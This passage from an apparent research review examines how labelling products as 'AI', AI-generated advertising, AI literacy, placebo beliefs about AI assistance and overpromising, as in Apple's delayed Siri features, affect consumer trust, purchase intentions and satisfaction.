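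Cicek and colleagues attribute the drop to lower emotional trust, the feeling of security in relying on something, as distinct from a reasoned judgement that it works. Participants who saw the label reported less emotional trust, and those who reported less of it were less willing to buy. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because people who had already decided against a product might have reported less trust in it for that reason.

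Mentioning AI lowered purchase intentions more for products that people see as risky, such as cars and tools that diagnose illness, than for vacuum cleaners and customer service. Cicek and colleagues reason that buyers are warier when a failure could cost them a lot of money or injure them. Buyers may also infer more from the word when the product is risky. "AI" on a vacuum cleaner might mean only that it avoids chair legs, but "AI" in the description of a car may suggest that the car drives itself. Somebody who then loses interest may be rejecting a self-driving car rather than reacting to the word.

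Gursoy offered Rogelberg two further explanations. One is that AI threatens people's sense of what makes humans special, and the other is that people can't see why a coffee maker needs AI. These don't fit together very well, because someone who thinks AI adds nothing to a product is unlikely to feel threatened by its power. A seller could at least answer customers who don't see the point by explaining what the AI does.

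The experiments are also old for the field. Birmingham (2024), in *Study*, reports that the marketer Lucio Ribeiro predicted in August 2024 that the negative reaction would fade as people got used to AI. Cicek and colleagues name cultural differences and people's changing knowledge of AI as limits on their results.

### Later tests of the label

The consultancy Irrational Labs tested the "AI" label on web pages for four real products with AI features. Its chief executive, Kristen Berman, described the results in a newsletter article (Poyar and Berman). The 767 participants saw either pages that prominently used terms such as "AI-powered" and "generative AI" or pages that described features and benefits without mentioning AI directly.

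The term "generative AI" significantly lowered people's expectations of how much the products would achieve. Trust hardly changed for most brands. The label did little to raise the price people were willing to pay, except for Superhuman, an email program. Berman's best guess is that mentioning AI helped explain Superhuman's name.

These results show no benefit, which is milder than the harm Cicek and colleagues found. The article gives the direction of the effects but no figures for them, so readers cannot tell whether "neutral" means a precise estimate near zero or an imprecise one. Irrational Labs sells advice on how to present products, and the article offers some. Only 15% of participants used AI daily, and Berman warns that the findings may not apply to early adopters.

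*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found the opposite effect on expectations. Researchers told people that AI was assisting them in a computer task based on Fitts' law, a formula for how long it takes to point at a target. This raised the performance people expected, but it did not affect their actual performance or how usable they found the system. "AI-assisted" may sound more helpful for a narrow technical task than "generative AI" does on a sales page. A label could also raise expectations and lower emotional trust at once, and its effect on purchases would then depend on which mattered more to the buyer.

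People sometimes prefer a company that uses AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment with 396 participants in which either an AI or a person was responsible for a company's compliance with moral rules. For a product with little obvious moral risk, intention to buy averaged 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the person (d = 0.42). For a product with more obvious moral risk, the averages were 4.86 and 4.48. People may want an impartial rule-checker to be cold, even though they dislike coldness in a doctor. The result does not contradict the finding about televisions, because the AI here worked behind the scenes and was compared with a human employee.

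Adding an explanation to the "AI" label may change its effect. Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, predicted that people would be keener to buy an AI product if they learned what human data the AI was trained on. An example is a ready meal developed by an AI system that had learned from millions of people's tastes. The first of their four experiments supported the prediction. This result suggests a way to sell products that already carry the label, but it doesn't show whether they would sell better without it.

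Customers may trust a hotel or restaurant service less when they learn that it uses AI, according to a later study from Gursoy's university that Hollenbeck reports in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*. This supports the earlier work, though a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

Almost all of this research measures what people say. The nearest thing to sales data is an anecdote in CX Today's *WordPress VIP Argues That Saying “AI” Could Be Costing You Customers*. Brian Alvey, chief technology officer of the web publishing company WordPress VIP, described a company that sold more of its higher-priced plans after it deleted the word "AI" but kept the feature. He gave no figures, and sales could have risen for other reasons.

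### Advertising lines for AI products

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) comes closer to testing a marketing story, although its advertising lines were very short. Pfeuffer published her plan for the study in advance (preregistration). In the study, 100 German-speaking adults each rated 16 invented products, eight smart fridges and eight voice assistants. Half the products came with an advertising line such as "Listens. Thinks things through." Twelve of the 16 also had a traffic-light symbol showing how well the product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI.

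Pfeuffer had expected the advertising lines to matter at least for products without a traffic light. For those products, however, she calculated that the trust ratings were about 6 times more likely if the lines had no effect than if they had one (a Bayes factor of about 6). The Bayes factor was about 50 for acceptance and 8 for intention to use. For products with a traffic light, the evidence against any effect of advertising was far stronger. The traffic light itself had a large effect, and products without one received ratings similar to those with a yellow light.

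This is better evidence than a merely non-significant result because it favours "no effect" over "some effect", but it does not rule out a tiny effect. The method compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects that includes fairly large ones, so it can favour "no effect" even when the true effect is slightly above zero. Participants also rated 16 products in a row, most with a bright symbol, and may have paid little attention to the slogans.

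Every product in the study was an AI product, so the results do not show whether the label helps. The advertising lines were generic praise and did not claim that AI would change the world. Pfeuffer suggests that a specific claim, such as a percentage gain in productivity, might work better. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, text about saving energy made AI thermostats more appealing. That text gave figures and a reason to want the product, which a slogan about a new era usually does not.

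### Advertisements and texts made by AI

In experiments, learning that AI made an advertisement often puts people off. In *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that people expressed less interest in buying food when its picture was labeled as AI-generated. They thought the image was less authentic, assumed less effort had gone into it, and expected the food to taste worse. The difference was larger when the food cost more.

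How people react to an AI label depends on what they use the product for. Cheng and Nam (2026), in *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, told some people that the model in a product photograph was AI-generated. For symbolic products, which people buy partly to show something about themselves, the label made the picture seem eerier and the product riskier, and it made people less inclined to express themselves through the product. The label did not have these effects for functional products.

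Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) combined TikTok data with six experiments and found that notices about AI-generated content also reduced engagement on social media, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Viewers felt less personally connected to creators who seemed to have put in less effort. But people can dislike the source of a message and still find it convincing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that the label made no significant difference to how much messages changed people's minds.

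The best behavioural evidence comes from a car-sales website in Asia. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers between November 2024 and August 2025 to see different summaries of customer reviews or, in a control group, no summary. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others only its strengths. Each summary had no label, a label crediting a human editor, or a label saying AI had generated it. The cars cost about $62,000 on average.

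| Summary | Label | Shoppers | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | – | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
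| Strengths only | AI | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

On summaries that listed strengths and weaknesses, the AI label produced 19% more dealer appointments per shopper than no label, but only about half as many purchases. Measuring only appointments would therefore have made the label look helpful. There were few purchases among the more than 44,000 people, 38 with the label and 70 without it, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

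Choi and colleagues think shoppers took both the praise and the criticism more seriously because they believed AI had processed many reviews. On this explanation, the praise brought shoppers to the dealer, and the criticism made them hesitate when they had to pay. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits the explanation, but the researchers did not measure what shoppers believed.

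The paper also says that the AI label increased purchases when summaries mentioned only strengths. Its sales counts give little support for this, since they were nearly the same with the label (87) and without it (85).

The experiment cannot show whether people want AI products, because the label described who had written the summary and the car was the same whichever version people saw. If Choi and colleagues are right, the label reduced sales because shoppers trusted the AI's account of the car's faults. In the experiments by Cicek and colleagues, the AI label reduced purchase intentions because people trusted the product less.

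### AI that helps staff or replaces them

Companies can also present AI as either an assistant to their employees or a substitute for them. In *The Augmentation Effect of Artificial Intelligence*, Vorobeva, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested this in two experiments on travel services. In one, 231 people read about boarding a plane with the help of a human employee, a robot, or both. In the other, 253 people read about checking in at a hotel. Participants then rated their willingness to accept the service from 1 to 9.

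| Who provides the service | Airline boarding | Hotel reception |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 7.33 | 7.07 |
| Employee and robot | 7.10 | 6.91 |
| Robot alone | 6.30 | 6.30 |

In both experiments, people were significantly less willing to accept the robot alone than the employee alone. Adding a robot to help the employee made no significant difference. People were more willing to accept a robot helping an employee than a robot working alone, but the difference was significant only for boarding and marginal at the hotel (p = 0.066, d of about 0.36). Participants in the hotel experiment also expected the robot alone to be less enjoyable, and those who expected less enjoyment thought the service was harder to use.

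Vorobeva and colleagues call this an effect of framing, but a guest who meets only a robot gets a different service from one who also meets a receptionist. To test framing alone, they could have described the same arrangement either as a robot taking over the paperwork or as a robot freeing the receptionist to talk to guests. Their results also give a company no reason to expect that adding AI will attract customers, because at best customers accepted it as readily as staff alone.

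The researchers also found that, among tweets about technology in travel, about 22% of those with words such as "replace" and "eliminate" were negative, compared with 6% of those with words such as "augment". Since "eliminate" is a harsher word than "augment" in most contexts, the difference is weak evidence about attitudes to AI.

A Gallup survey on advertising found a similar preference. Americans seem willing to accept AI as a creative tool in ads but are less comfortable when it replaces people's images and voices.

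### Surveys about tiredness with AI

A survey for WordPress VIP attracted attention in June 2026 for finding that 60% of American consumers consider AI in a brand's messaging a turnoff. The polling company Talker Research questioned 1,200 American adults and 800 decision-makers at large companies in April, according to Demand Gen Report's *Consumers Lack Trust in AI Search Results*. A sample of 1,200 adults is large enough for a national estimate if Talker Research chose it well, but WordPress VIP's *Future of the Web 2026* (2026) does not state how the company chose the sample or give the exact question.

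"AI in a brand's messaging" could mean messages that boast about AI or messages that AI wrote. In *Ludzie mają dość. Nowe badanie to lektura obowiązkowa producentów elektroniki* (2026), the Polish technology site Spider's Web took the phrase to be about brands that call everything AI-powered. Demand Gen Report described the complaint as one about businesses that use AI in their messaging, which fits either meaning. Respondents may not all have had the same meaning in mind.

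WordPress VIP also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells web publishing to large companies and its report recommends its product as the foundation for a site that feels human. Others have also reported some of the findings in stronger terms than the original. Spider's Web wrote that 86% of respondents do not fully trust AI answers. In the original report, 86% said they always or sometimes check the source after reading an AI summary, which a trusting but careful reader might also do.

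A Harris Poll for the advertising trade association 4As and the advertising company Infillion points the same way, with similar weaknesses. Marketing Brew reports that 65% of consumers in the poll said they would love brands never to mention "meaningless AI marketing again", and 54% were annoyed by how much they hear about AI. The first question was leading, because few people would defend marketing described to them as meaningless.

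In a Gartner (2026) survey of 1,539 American consumers, conducted in October 2025, half said they would rather buy from brands that do not use generative AI in messages, advertising and other content aimed at consumers. The question was about how companies make their advertising, so the result does not show that consumers reject AI products. People can also be tired of hearing about AI and still use it. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American adults, 54% were getting tired of hearing about AI, and 69% used it at least occasionally.

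### Why companies keep the label

Companies are using the "AI" label more. Marketing Brew cites Sensor Tower data showing double-digit growth in advertising that contains AI-related terms, in fields including health and financial services. The term "AI-powered" is especially popular.

Sometimes "AI" is the clearest description of a product. Meta could hardly sell Muse without saying that it is AI, and a customer who searches for an AI note-taker is more likely to find a page that contains those words. Leaving the word out is different from denying that a product uses AI. In *AI-washing* (2025), false denials sharply reduced people's intention to buy, while false claims to use AI did not.

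Poyar and Berman suggest that companies also use the label for investors and analysts, who may value an AI company more highly. They offer no data, but the idea fits Google's keynotes, which address investors as well as customers. This motive explains the wording of press releases and annual reports, which investors read, better than the wording on a vacuum cleaner's box.

Rivals may matter more. Birmingham cites a survey by the software company Qualtrics in which 75% of managers responsible for customer experience felt pressure to build generative AI into their strategy. The survey result concerns using AI rather than advertising it, but a television without the label may look outdated once every competing model is "AI-powered". In the television experiment by Cicek and colleagues, each group saw only one version of the description, and a label that deters people when they judge a product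 alone could still help when products stand side by side in a shop. Every manufacturer might then keep using the label, even if all of them would sell more without it.

A label can also increase sales while making most people less interested. Suppose a website has 1,000 visitors, and 100 of them are enthusiastic about AI. Without the label, 10% of the enthusiasts and 2% of the others buy the product, for a total of 28 sales. With the label, 25% of the enthusiasts and 1% of the others buy it, for a total of 34. A survey of all visitors would probably find that the label had lowered the average intention to buy, yet the company would be right to keep it. These figures are invented, but Berman's warning about early adopters suggests such differences are plausible, especially for new software.

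The remaining possibility is that companies are wrong about what buyers want. Gursoy told Rogelberg that brands have largely overestimated how much consumers trust AI. CXM's *Consumers Have Yet to Find a Brand that Uses AI in Messaging* says that marketing teams assume a mention of AI makes a company look advanced. Neither compares marketers' predictions with what customers then buy, so neither shows that companies are wrong.

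How long such a mistake could last depends on how a company sells. An online shop can show the label to a random half of its visitors and compare sales with the other half. If a shop with many visitors keeps the label after such a test, it probably has a good reason. A manufacturer that prints the same box for every shop in the country never sees how the product would have sold without the word.

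## Wonder, expectation and who is persuaded

An "AI" label that puts off most shoppers can still pay for itself if it strongly attracts a minority, so sellers have a reason to find out who that minority is. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, but most people expect the opposite. Of 301 online panel members surveyed, about 64% expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more, 17% expected them to want to use it less, and the rest expected no relationship. Smaller polls of business students and of X and LinkedIn users gave similar results. All 36 senior executives surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

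In seven studies, with one important exception, Tully and colleagues found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally keener on AI. The researchers think this is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. If they are right, presenting AI as revolutionary could increase use by adding to people's sense of wonder, and it should work best on people who know little about the technology.

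### Seven studies of AI literacy

AI literacy here means tested knowledge of how AI works, not confidence in that knowledge. Tully and colleagues measured it with two multiple-choice tests, a 25-question test they wrote themselves and a 17-question test they had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT draft.

The first study compared countries instead of individuals. The researchers took scores for AI "talent" in 27 countries from an index by the company Tortoise Media. They compared these with a late-2021 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked whether people agreed with four statements about AI products. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's talent score (a coefficient of −8.80 on a logarithmic scale), and closer to 4 points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy.

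The talent score counts people with AI jobs, programming activity and coursework, so a country could score highly while most of its citizens know little about AI. The survey statements also measure several different things. One was the revolutionary claim that AI products would "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years, which people can believe while dreading the change. But the pattern held for each statement separately, so people in countries with less AI talent were more likely both to accept the revolutionary claim and to say that AI makes life easier.

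The other six studies tested individuals:

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans, chosen to resemble the population | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
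| 5 | 1,000 members of an online panel | General readiness to adopt AI (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks that seem to need human traits (1 to 7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | The same panel, other half | The same, for ten tasks that don't | +0.08 |

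In Study 4, someone who answered 18 questions correctly would on average rate AI half a point lower than someone who answered 13. The reported statistics imply that differences in literacy accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's preferences in that study, but only about 0.5% of the variation in general readiness to adopt AI in Study 5.

In the student study, participants saw a one-page report that ChatGPT had written and imagined having free access to the chatbot. They said how they would use it for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice, with options from not using it at all to handing in its text unedited. Students who know about chatbots' mistakes might use them just as readily but edit more, so the researchers also looked at whether students would use the chatbot at all. Those with lower scores were still more likely to use it. About 42% of the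 students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but leaving them out did not change whether the result was statistically significant.

### Magic and awe

When an AI system writes a love poem, someone who doesn't know how it works may infer that it has feelings, or something like them. Tully and colleagues argue that this makes AI seem magical, and that the resulting awe makes people want to use it. Someone who knows that the system learned patterns from a large amount of text can explain the poem without assuming the system has feelings, much as a card trick stops inspiring wonder once a person knows how it works.

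To test this, the researchers asked people in Study 4 how far they agreed with statements such as that AI "seems like wizardry". In Study 5 they also asked about awe, including whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. People with lower AI literacy saw AI as more magical and felt more awe. In Study 5, for each extra correct answer on the literacy test, people scored 0.13 points lower on perceived magic and 0.14 lower on awe.

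The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things a third accounts for. For example, people who live near a park might be healthier and also walk more. If people who walk more are healthier wherever they live, walking may account for part of the link between parks and health. In Study 4, perceived magic accounted for an estimated −0.01 to −0.03 of a total link of −0.10. So even if the explanation is right, magic accounts for perhaps a tenth to a third of the link in the sample most like the American population. In Study 5, the estimated effect through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link.

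Mediation analysis can't prove that seeing AI as magical makes people want to use it. People who already like AI may be more inclined to call it magical, or something else, such as a love of novelty, could make people both see magic in AI and want to use it. The analysis would look much the same in each case, because the researchers measured literacy, wonder and willingness but did not change any of them.

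None of the studies randomly assigned people to see either "magical" or plain advertising. Tully and colleagues nevertheless suggest that companies selling to people with low AI literacy may benefit from promoting "an aura of magic", and that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing. They add that companies should not exploit such customers. Some companies already present AI as magic, such as Canva, which calls a function "magic design", but it is still unknown whether this wins customers.

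### Where the pattern reverses

Study 7 is the best test of the explanation because the researchers randomly assigned the tasks that participants considered. The two sets of tasks covered the same ten fields, including cooking, fashion and health care. In news, for instance, half of the participants considered an AI writing an opinionated editorial, which seems to need human traits such as beliefs, and the other half considered an AI checking facts and sources. Participants with lower literacy were more open to AI for tasks that seem to need human traits and less open to it for the other tasks.

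This reversal fits the idea that people with low literacy respond to AI doing something that seems human, and it is hard to explain if they simply like technology. But at average literacy, participants rated AI 1.17 points lower for the humanlike tasks than for the others. By the study's coefficients, even people whose literacy was one standard deviation below average rated it about 0.6 points lower. Low literacy therefore seems to have made people less reluctant to give AI humanlike tasks, though they still preferred it for other tasks. A company that presents its chatbot as a poet may impress these customers, but they may still prefer one that checks facts.

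Careless answering could also produce some of the results. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a literacy test and give ratings that average near the middle of the scale. If most other people strongly prefer a human for a task, a middling rating looks like openness to AI. Middling ratings could also produce the reversal if attentive participants favoured AI for the other tasks. In all the later studies, Tully and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, such as subtracting 4 from 12. This probably caught the most careless participants, but not those who did the sum and then rushed through the rest.

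### Wanting AI while doubting it

In Study 5, people with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. In a follow-up to Study 6, they thought it less ethical to use AI for the tasks. They still wanted AI more, and the link between lower literacy and wanting AI was stronger after statistical adjustment for their fears and their doubts about its abilities.

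This finding partly conflicts with the technology acceptance model, in which people intend to use a system largely because they think it is useful. The conflict is only partial because the questions about capability covered tasks such as composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. Someone can doubt that AI could land a plane and still find it very useful for writing a cover letter. The finding still suggests that a company could make people more willing to adopt AI without persuading them that it works better or is safer.

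### Do people who know more use AI less?

Surveys in the United States have repeatedly found that people with university degrees are more likely to have used ChatGPT than people without them. This can be consistent with Tully and colleagues' findings because education and AI literacy are different things. A lawyer may use a language model every day because her job consists of reading and writing, yet know nothing about how it works. Education also affects people's jobs and incomes, and therefore whether they have much use for AI or an employer who pays for it.

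The difference between education and AI literacy only partly resolves the conflict. In Study 3, people who knew more about history, biology, geography and literature also tended to know more about AI (a correlation of 0.51), and they reported using AI tools less. The participants were people who do paid tasks online, so this may be weak evidence about the lawyer. Most of the other studies measured what people said they would prefer, which can differ from what their work leads them to do.

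Results can also depend on whether researchers test people's knowledge or ask them to rate it themselves. In *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy*, Wan, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of university students. Students with higher AI literacy tended to have higher self-efficacy, the belief that they can succeed at something. The link was stronger in studies where researchers designed their own questionnaires than in those that used objective tests. People who feel confident in general may also rate their knowledge of AI highly, so a survey that finds AI enthusiasts "more AI-literate" may have measured confidence.

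The closest check on the original findings is a reanalysis of Study 3, the only one of the seven studies that asked about past use of real products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reproduced the overall result from the public data, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant in the previous six months. For each of the other kinds, 65% to 78% had not used one.

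The link was strong only for the less popular tools. For each standard deviation of extra literacy, the odds that someone had used one of them fell by about a third. He estimated that 50% of people with very low literacy (two standard deviations below average) had used such a tool, compared with 18% of those with very high literacy (two above). For writing assistants, the estimate fell only from 73% to 65%, and the link was not statistically significant. It became significant when he used the original study's control variables, which include a general readiness to adopt technology, so he leaves open whether literacy affects the use of ChatGPT.

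Inouzhe Valdes argues that people with lower literacy are more likely to try unusual AI products, but not necessarily to use them intensively. For a seller, that would mean more trials without more loyal customers. The data fit this reading but can't confirm it, because nobody tracked which products participants kept using. The data could also reflect careless answering. When most people have never used a tool, someone who ticks boxes at random will look like an unusually keen user of it. Random answers stand out less for a tool that many people use. He decided to split the tools after the original results were known, so a new sample would be a fairer test.

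### The placebo effect of AI

A story about AI could also affect people after they start using a product. In medicine, patients who take a sugar pill may feel better because they expect it to help. The placebo effect of AI is a similar change in how well people perform, or think they performed, because they believe AI is helping them. Researchers can test for it by telling participants that they have help from an AI system that doesn't exist.

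Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble letters to form English words. The first experiment had 369 participants, of whom 255 were included in the analysis. Everyone had the same 20 puzzles. One group read that nothing would adjust the difficulty, a second that the system would adjust it according to their mistakes, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. The second group expected to do better than the first and afterwards felt that they had. The webcam description had no clear effect. All three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles, with no significant differences between them.

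In the second experiment, each person did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers analysed data from 75 of the 100 people they recruited. This time people expected to do better with the AI, solving about 24 puzzles with it and 21 without it, perhaps because they could compare the two conditions directly. Afterwards, they also rated their performance higher with the AI, although they solved 61% of the puzzles either way.

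Participants who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do somewhat better with it. That doesn't show that expectation improved their performance, because the researchers did not control how much benefit each person expected.

Feeling helped also did not make people eager to use the system. In the first experiment, the two groups with a supposed assistant rated their intention to use it at about 10 and 9 on a scale from 3 to 21, below the midpoint of 12. Perhaps few people want an assistant for word puzzles, however well it seems to work.

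Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce the opposite effect. In a laboratory, 64 people saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters it had been. Half read that an AI system would improve their performance and reduce stress. The others read that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Everyone did the task twice, once with the AI supposedly adjusting the pace through electrodes on their fingers and once with it supposedly off.

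Whichever description they had read, people tended to think they scored higher with the AI on. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 out of 200 with it on and 130 with it off. They were also slightly faster with it on (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%). This improvement could be a placebo effect, but it was similar among people who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, which would be odd if belief caused it.

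Some people may have expected the AI to help because they had not read the warning properly. Kloft and colleagues tested this online with 90 people, all of whom read the negative description. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This quizzed group still expected to do slightly better overall with the AI, rating it 4.6 on a scale where 4 meant no difference, compared with 5.1 in the unquizzed group. But the quizzed group did not clearly expect more correct answers, whereas the unquizzed group expected about 20 more out of 200. A warning can therefore lower expectations if people take it in. Many customers read product descriptions at least as carelessly as the unquizzed group did.

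These experiments date from before most people had much experience with AI assistants. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, the 2026 study in which people believed AI was helping them point at targets, tested the same idea with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers told 28 students that software was predicting their movements in one round and that a sensor was reading their body's signals in another. They staged a connection error to make the software seem real. On average, the students rated their expected performance at 3.6 out of 7 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 in both rounds with the supposed AI. Their actual performance did not improve, and they found the task about as demanding in every round. In interviews, participants still described the mouse with the supposed predictive software as "smoother" and "faster".

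The sensor story was much more elaborate than the software story but did not raise expectations any further. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a grander description adds much once people have heard that a product involves AI.

Higher expectations also don't necessarily lead to sales, as the experiments on the "AI" label suggest. Participants in the placebo experiments could not choose whether to use the supposed AI.

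### What people already believe

When Kloft and colleagues asked the online participants to explain their expectations, about half of the 180 answers expressed trust in AI or described it as a helpful assistant, and only 13 were hostile. One person was sure the system would improve performance because AI models "enhance our performances". People seem to have relied more on what they already thought of AI than on a text that said this particular system made things worse.

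General attitudes may also predict whether people use AI when they have a choice. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who were more optimistic about AI were more likely to use it on a task. How much they enjoyed thinking made no significant difference. Attitudes may partly result from use, since people who have found AI helpful have good reason to be optimistic about it.

If general beliefs matter more than the text on one product's page, experiments that vary only that text will find little effect, even if years of talk about AI have changed what people expect. Pfeuffer's finding that short advertising lines made no difference to ratings of AI products would then show only that a slogan adds little to what people already think, not that the broader portrayal of AI has no effect. But the placebo experiments don't show that marketing created these beliefs. Friends, films, news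 and experience with good AI products also contribute. People are wrong to expect help from an AI that doesn't exist, as in those experiments, but they are often right to expect it from a current chatbot.

### Humanlike descriptions of AI

Critics of AI marketing often object to words that make software sound human, such as "thinks" and "understands". If humanlike qualities make AI seem magical, these words might also make people more impressed by it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words change people's views of AI.

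The researchers edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. They made two versions for each topic, giving four packets of seven or eight pages. One version of the language model articles said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet contained unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. The researchers had 815 American participants after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

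Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether it is good for society. The researchers compared how much views changed among readers of the humanlike and plain versions. Like Pfeuffer, they used Bayes factors, which can distinguish evidence of no meaningful difference from a failure to find one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

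*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a study of 122 students who read about an AI that gave dangerous health advice. Students with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when the text described it as acting than when it described it as a tool. Across all the students, average ratings of the AI's responsibility were almost the same for both wordings, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100, so the finding depends on the difference between less and more experienced readers.

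Hou and colleagues did not ask whether participants would buy or use anything. Their two versions may also have inspired equal wonder. In both, participants read that language models defy established mathematical theories and have had "runaway success". A reader could find that awe-inspiring whether the models "behave in ways" or "exhibit patterns" that surprise mathematicians. The experiment therefore tests humanlike wording more than it tests Tully and colleagues' idea about magic.

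The packet about catastrophic dangers did change people's minds. Its 97 readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, though their views on who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. This packet had no comparison group, but the other packets came with the same questions and took about as long to read. A text can evidently change some opinions of AI in one sitting, at least when it gives people new reasons to worry rather than only using different verbs.

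## What happens when the promise is not kept

Advertising can raise people's expectations of an AI product within minutes. When they try it, they may find an expectation gap, which is the difference between what the company led them to expect and what the product does. The best-known account of this gap's effects is expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out in 1980 and tested in a field study of flu vaccination.

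In this theory, people form an expectation before they use something and afterwards compare their experience with it. They are more satisfied if the product turns out better than they expected and less satisfied if it turns out worse, so the same product can please one person and annoy another. Expectations also have a direct effect in the opposite direction, because people tend to judge a product more kindly if they had high hopes for it. If *E* is the expectation, *P* is how well the product seems to perform and *S* is satisfaction, a simple version of the theory is:

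*S* = *aE* + *b*(*P* − *E*) = *bP* + (*a* − *b*)*E*

Here *a* is the weight of people's expectations, and *b* is the weight of the gap between the product's performance and those expectations. Raising expectations lowers satisfaction only if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose a product performs at 5 and a campaign raises expectations from 5 to 7. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, satisfaction falls from 1.5 to 1.1. If the weights are swapped, satisfaction rises from 2.5 to 2.9.

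Expectations can also change how well a product seems to perform. The students who believed that software was predicting their mouse movements found the mouse smoother, although they did no better with it. When performance is hard to judge, high expectations may therefore narrow the gap between what was promised and what people experience. They are much less likely to do so when the product plainly lacks an advertised function.

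### More people try it, fewer stay

A company might accept some disappointment in exchange for more customers. Suppose it could show either a modest or a grand campaign to 10,000 people. These figures are invented:

| Campaign | Try the product | Share of them who stay | Become users | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1,000 (10%) | 40% | 400 (4%) | 600 |
| Grand, with some disappointment | 1,500 (15%) | 30% | 450 (4.5%) | 1,050 |
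| Grand, with more disappointment | 1,500 (15%) | 25% | 375 (3.75%) | 1,125 |

The grand campaign breaks even at a retention rate of about 27%, since 27% of 15% is about 4%. Above that rate, exaggeration gives better results, at least until the people who left start warning their friends.

Even if the grand campaign disappointed nobody, retention could be lower because the extra 500 people may have been less interested from the start. If the original 1,000 behaved as before, 400 of them would stay, and retention would be about 27% even if all 500 newcomers left. A figure below that would mean that the campaign had driven away people whom a modest one would have kept.

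Sensor Tower estimated that Muse retained 30% of its users after seven days. We can't tell from this whether Meta promised too much, because nobody knows how many people a plainer campaign would have attracted and kept. A broken promise also affects a company differently when customers pay in advance. A company that sells an expensive phone, for example, has the money before the buyer discovers what is missing.

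### Apple Intelligence

In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer devices. The most ambitious was a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. It would use information stored on a person's phone, recognize what was on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps. When the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, Apple promoted the new Siri in advertisements, including one with the actor Bella Ramsey.

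Apple's phones arrived without the AI features it had advertised. According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026), the advertisements had been running for several months when Apple delayed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the ads. Nover, in *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*, cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it.

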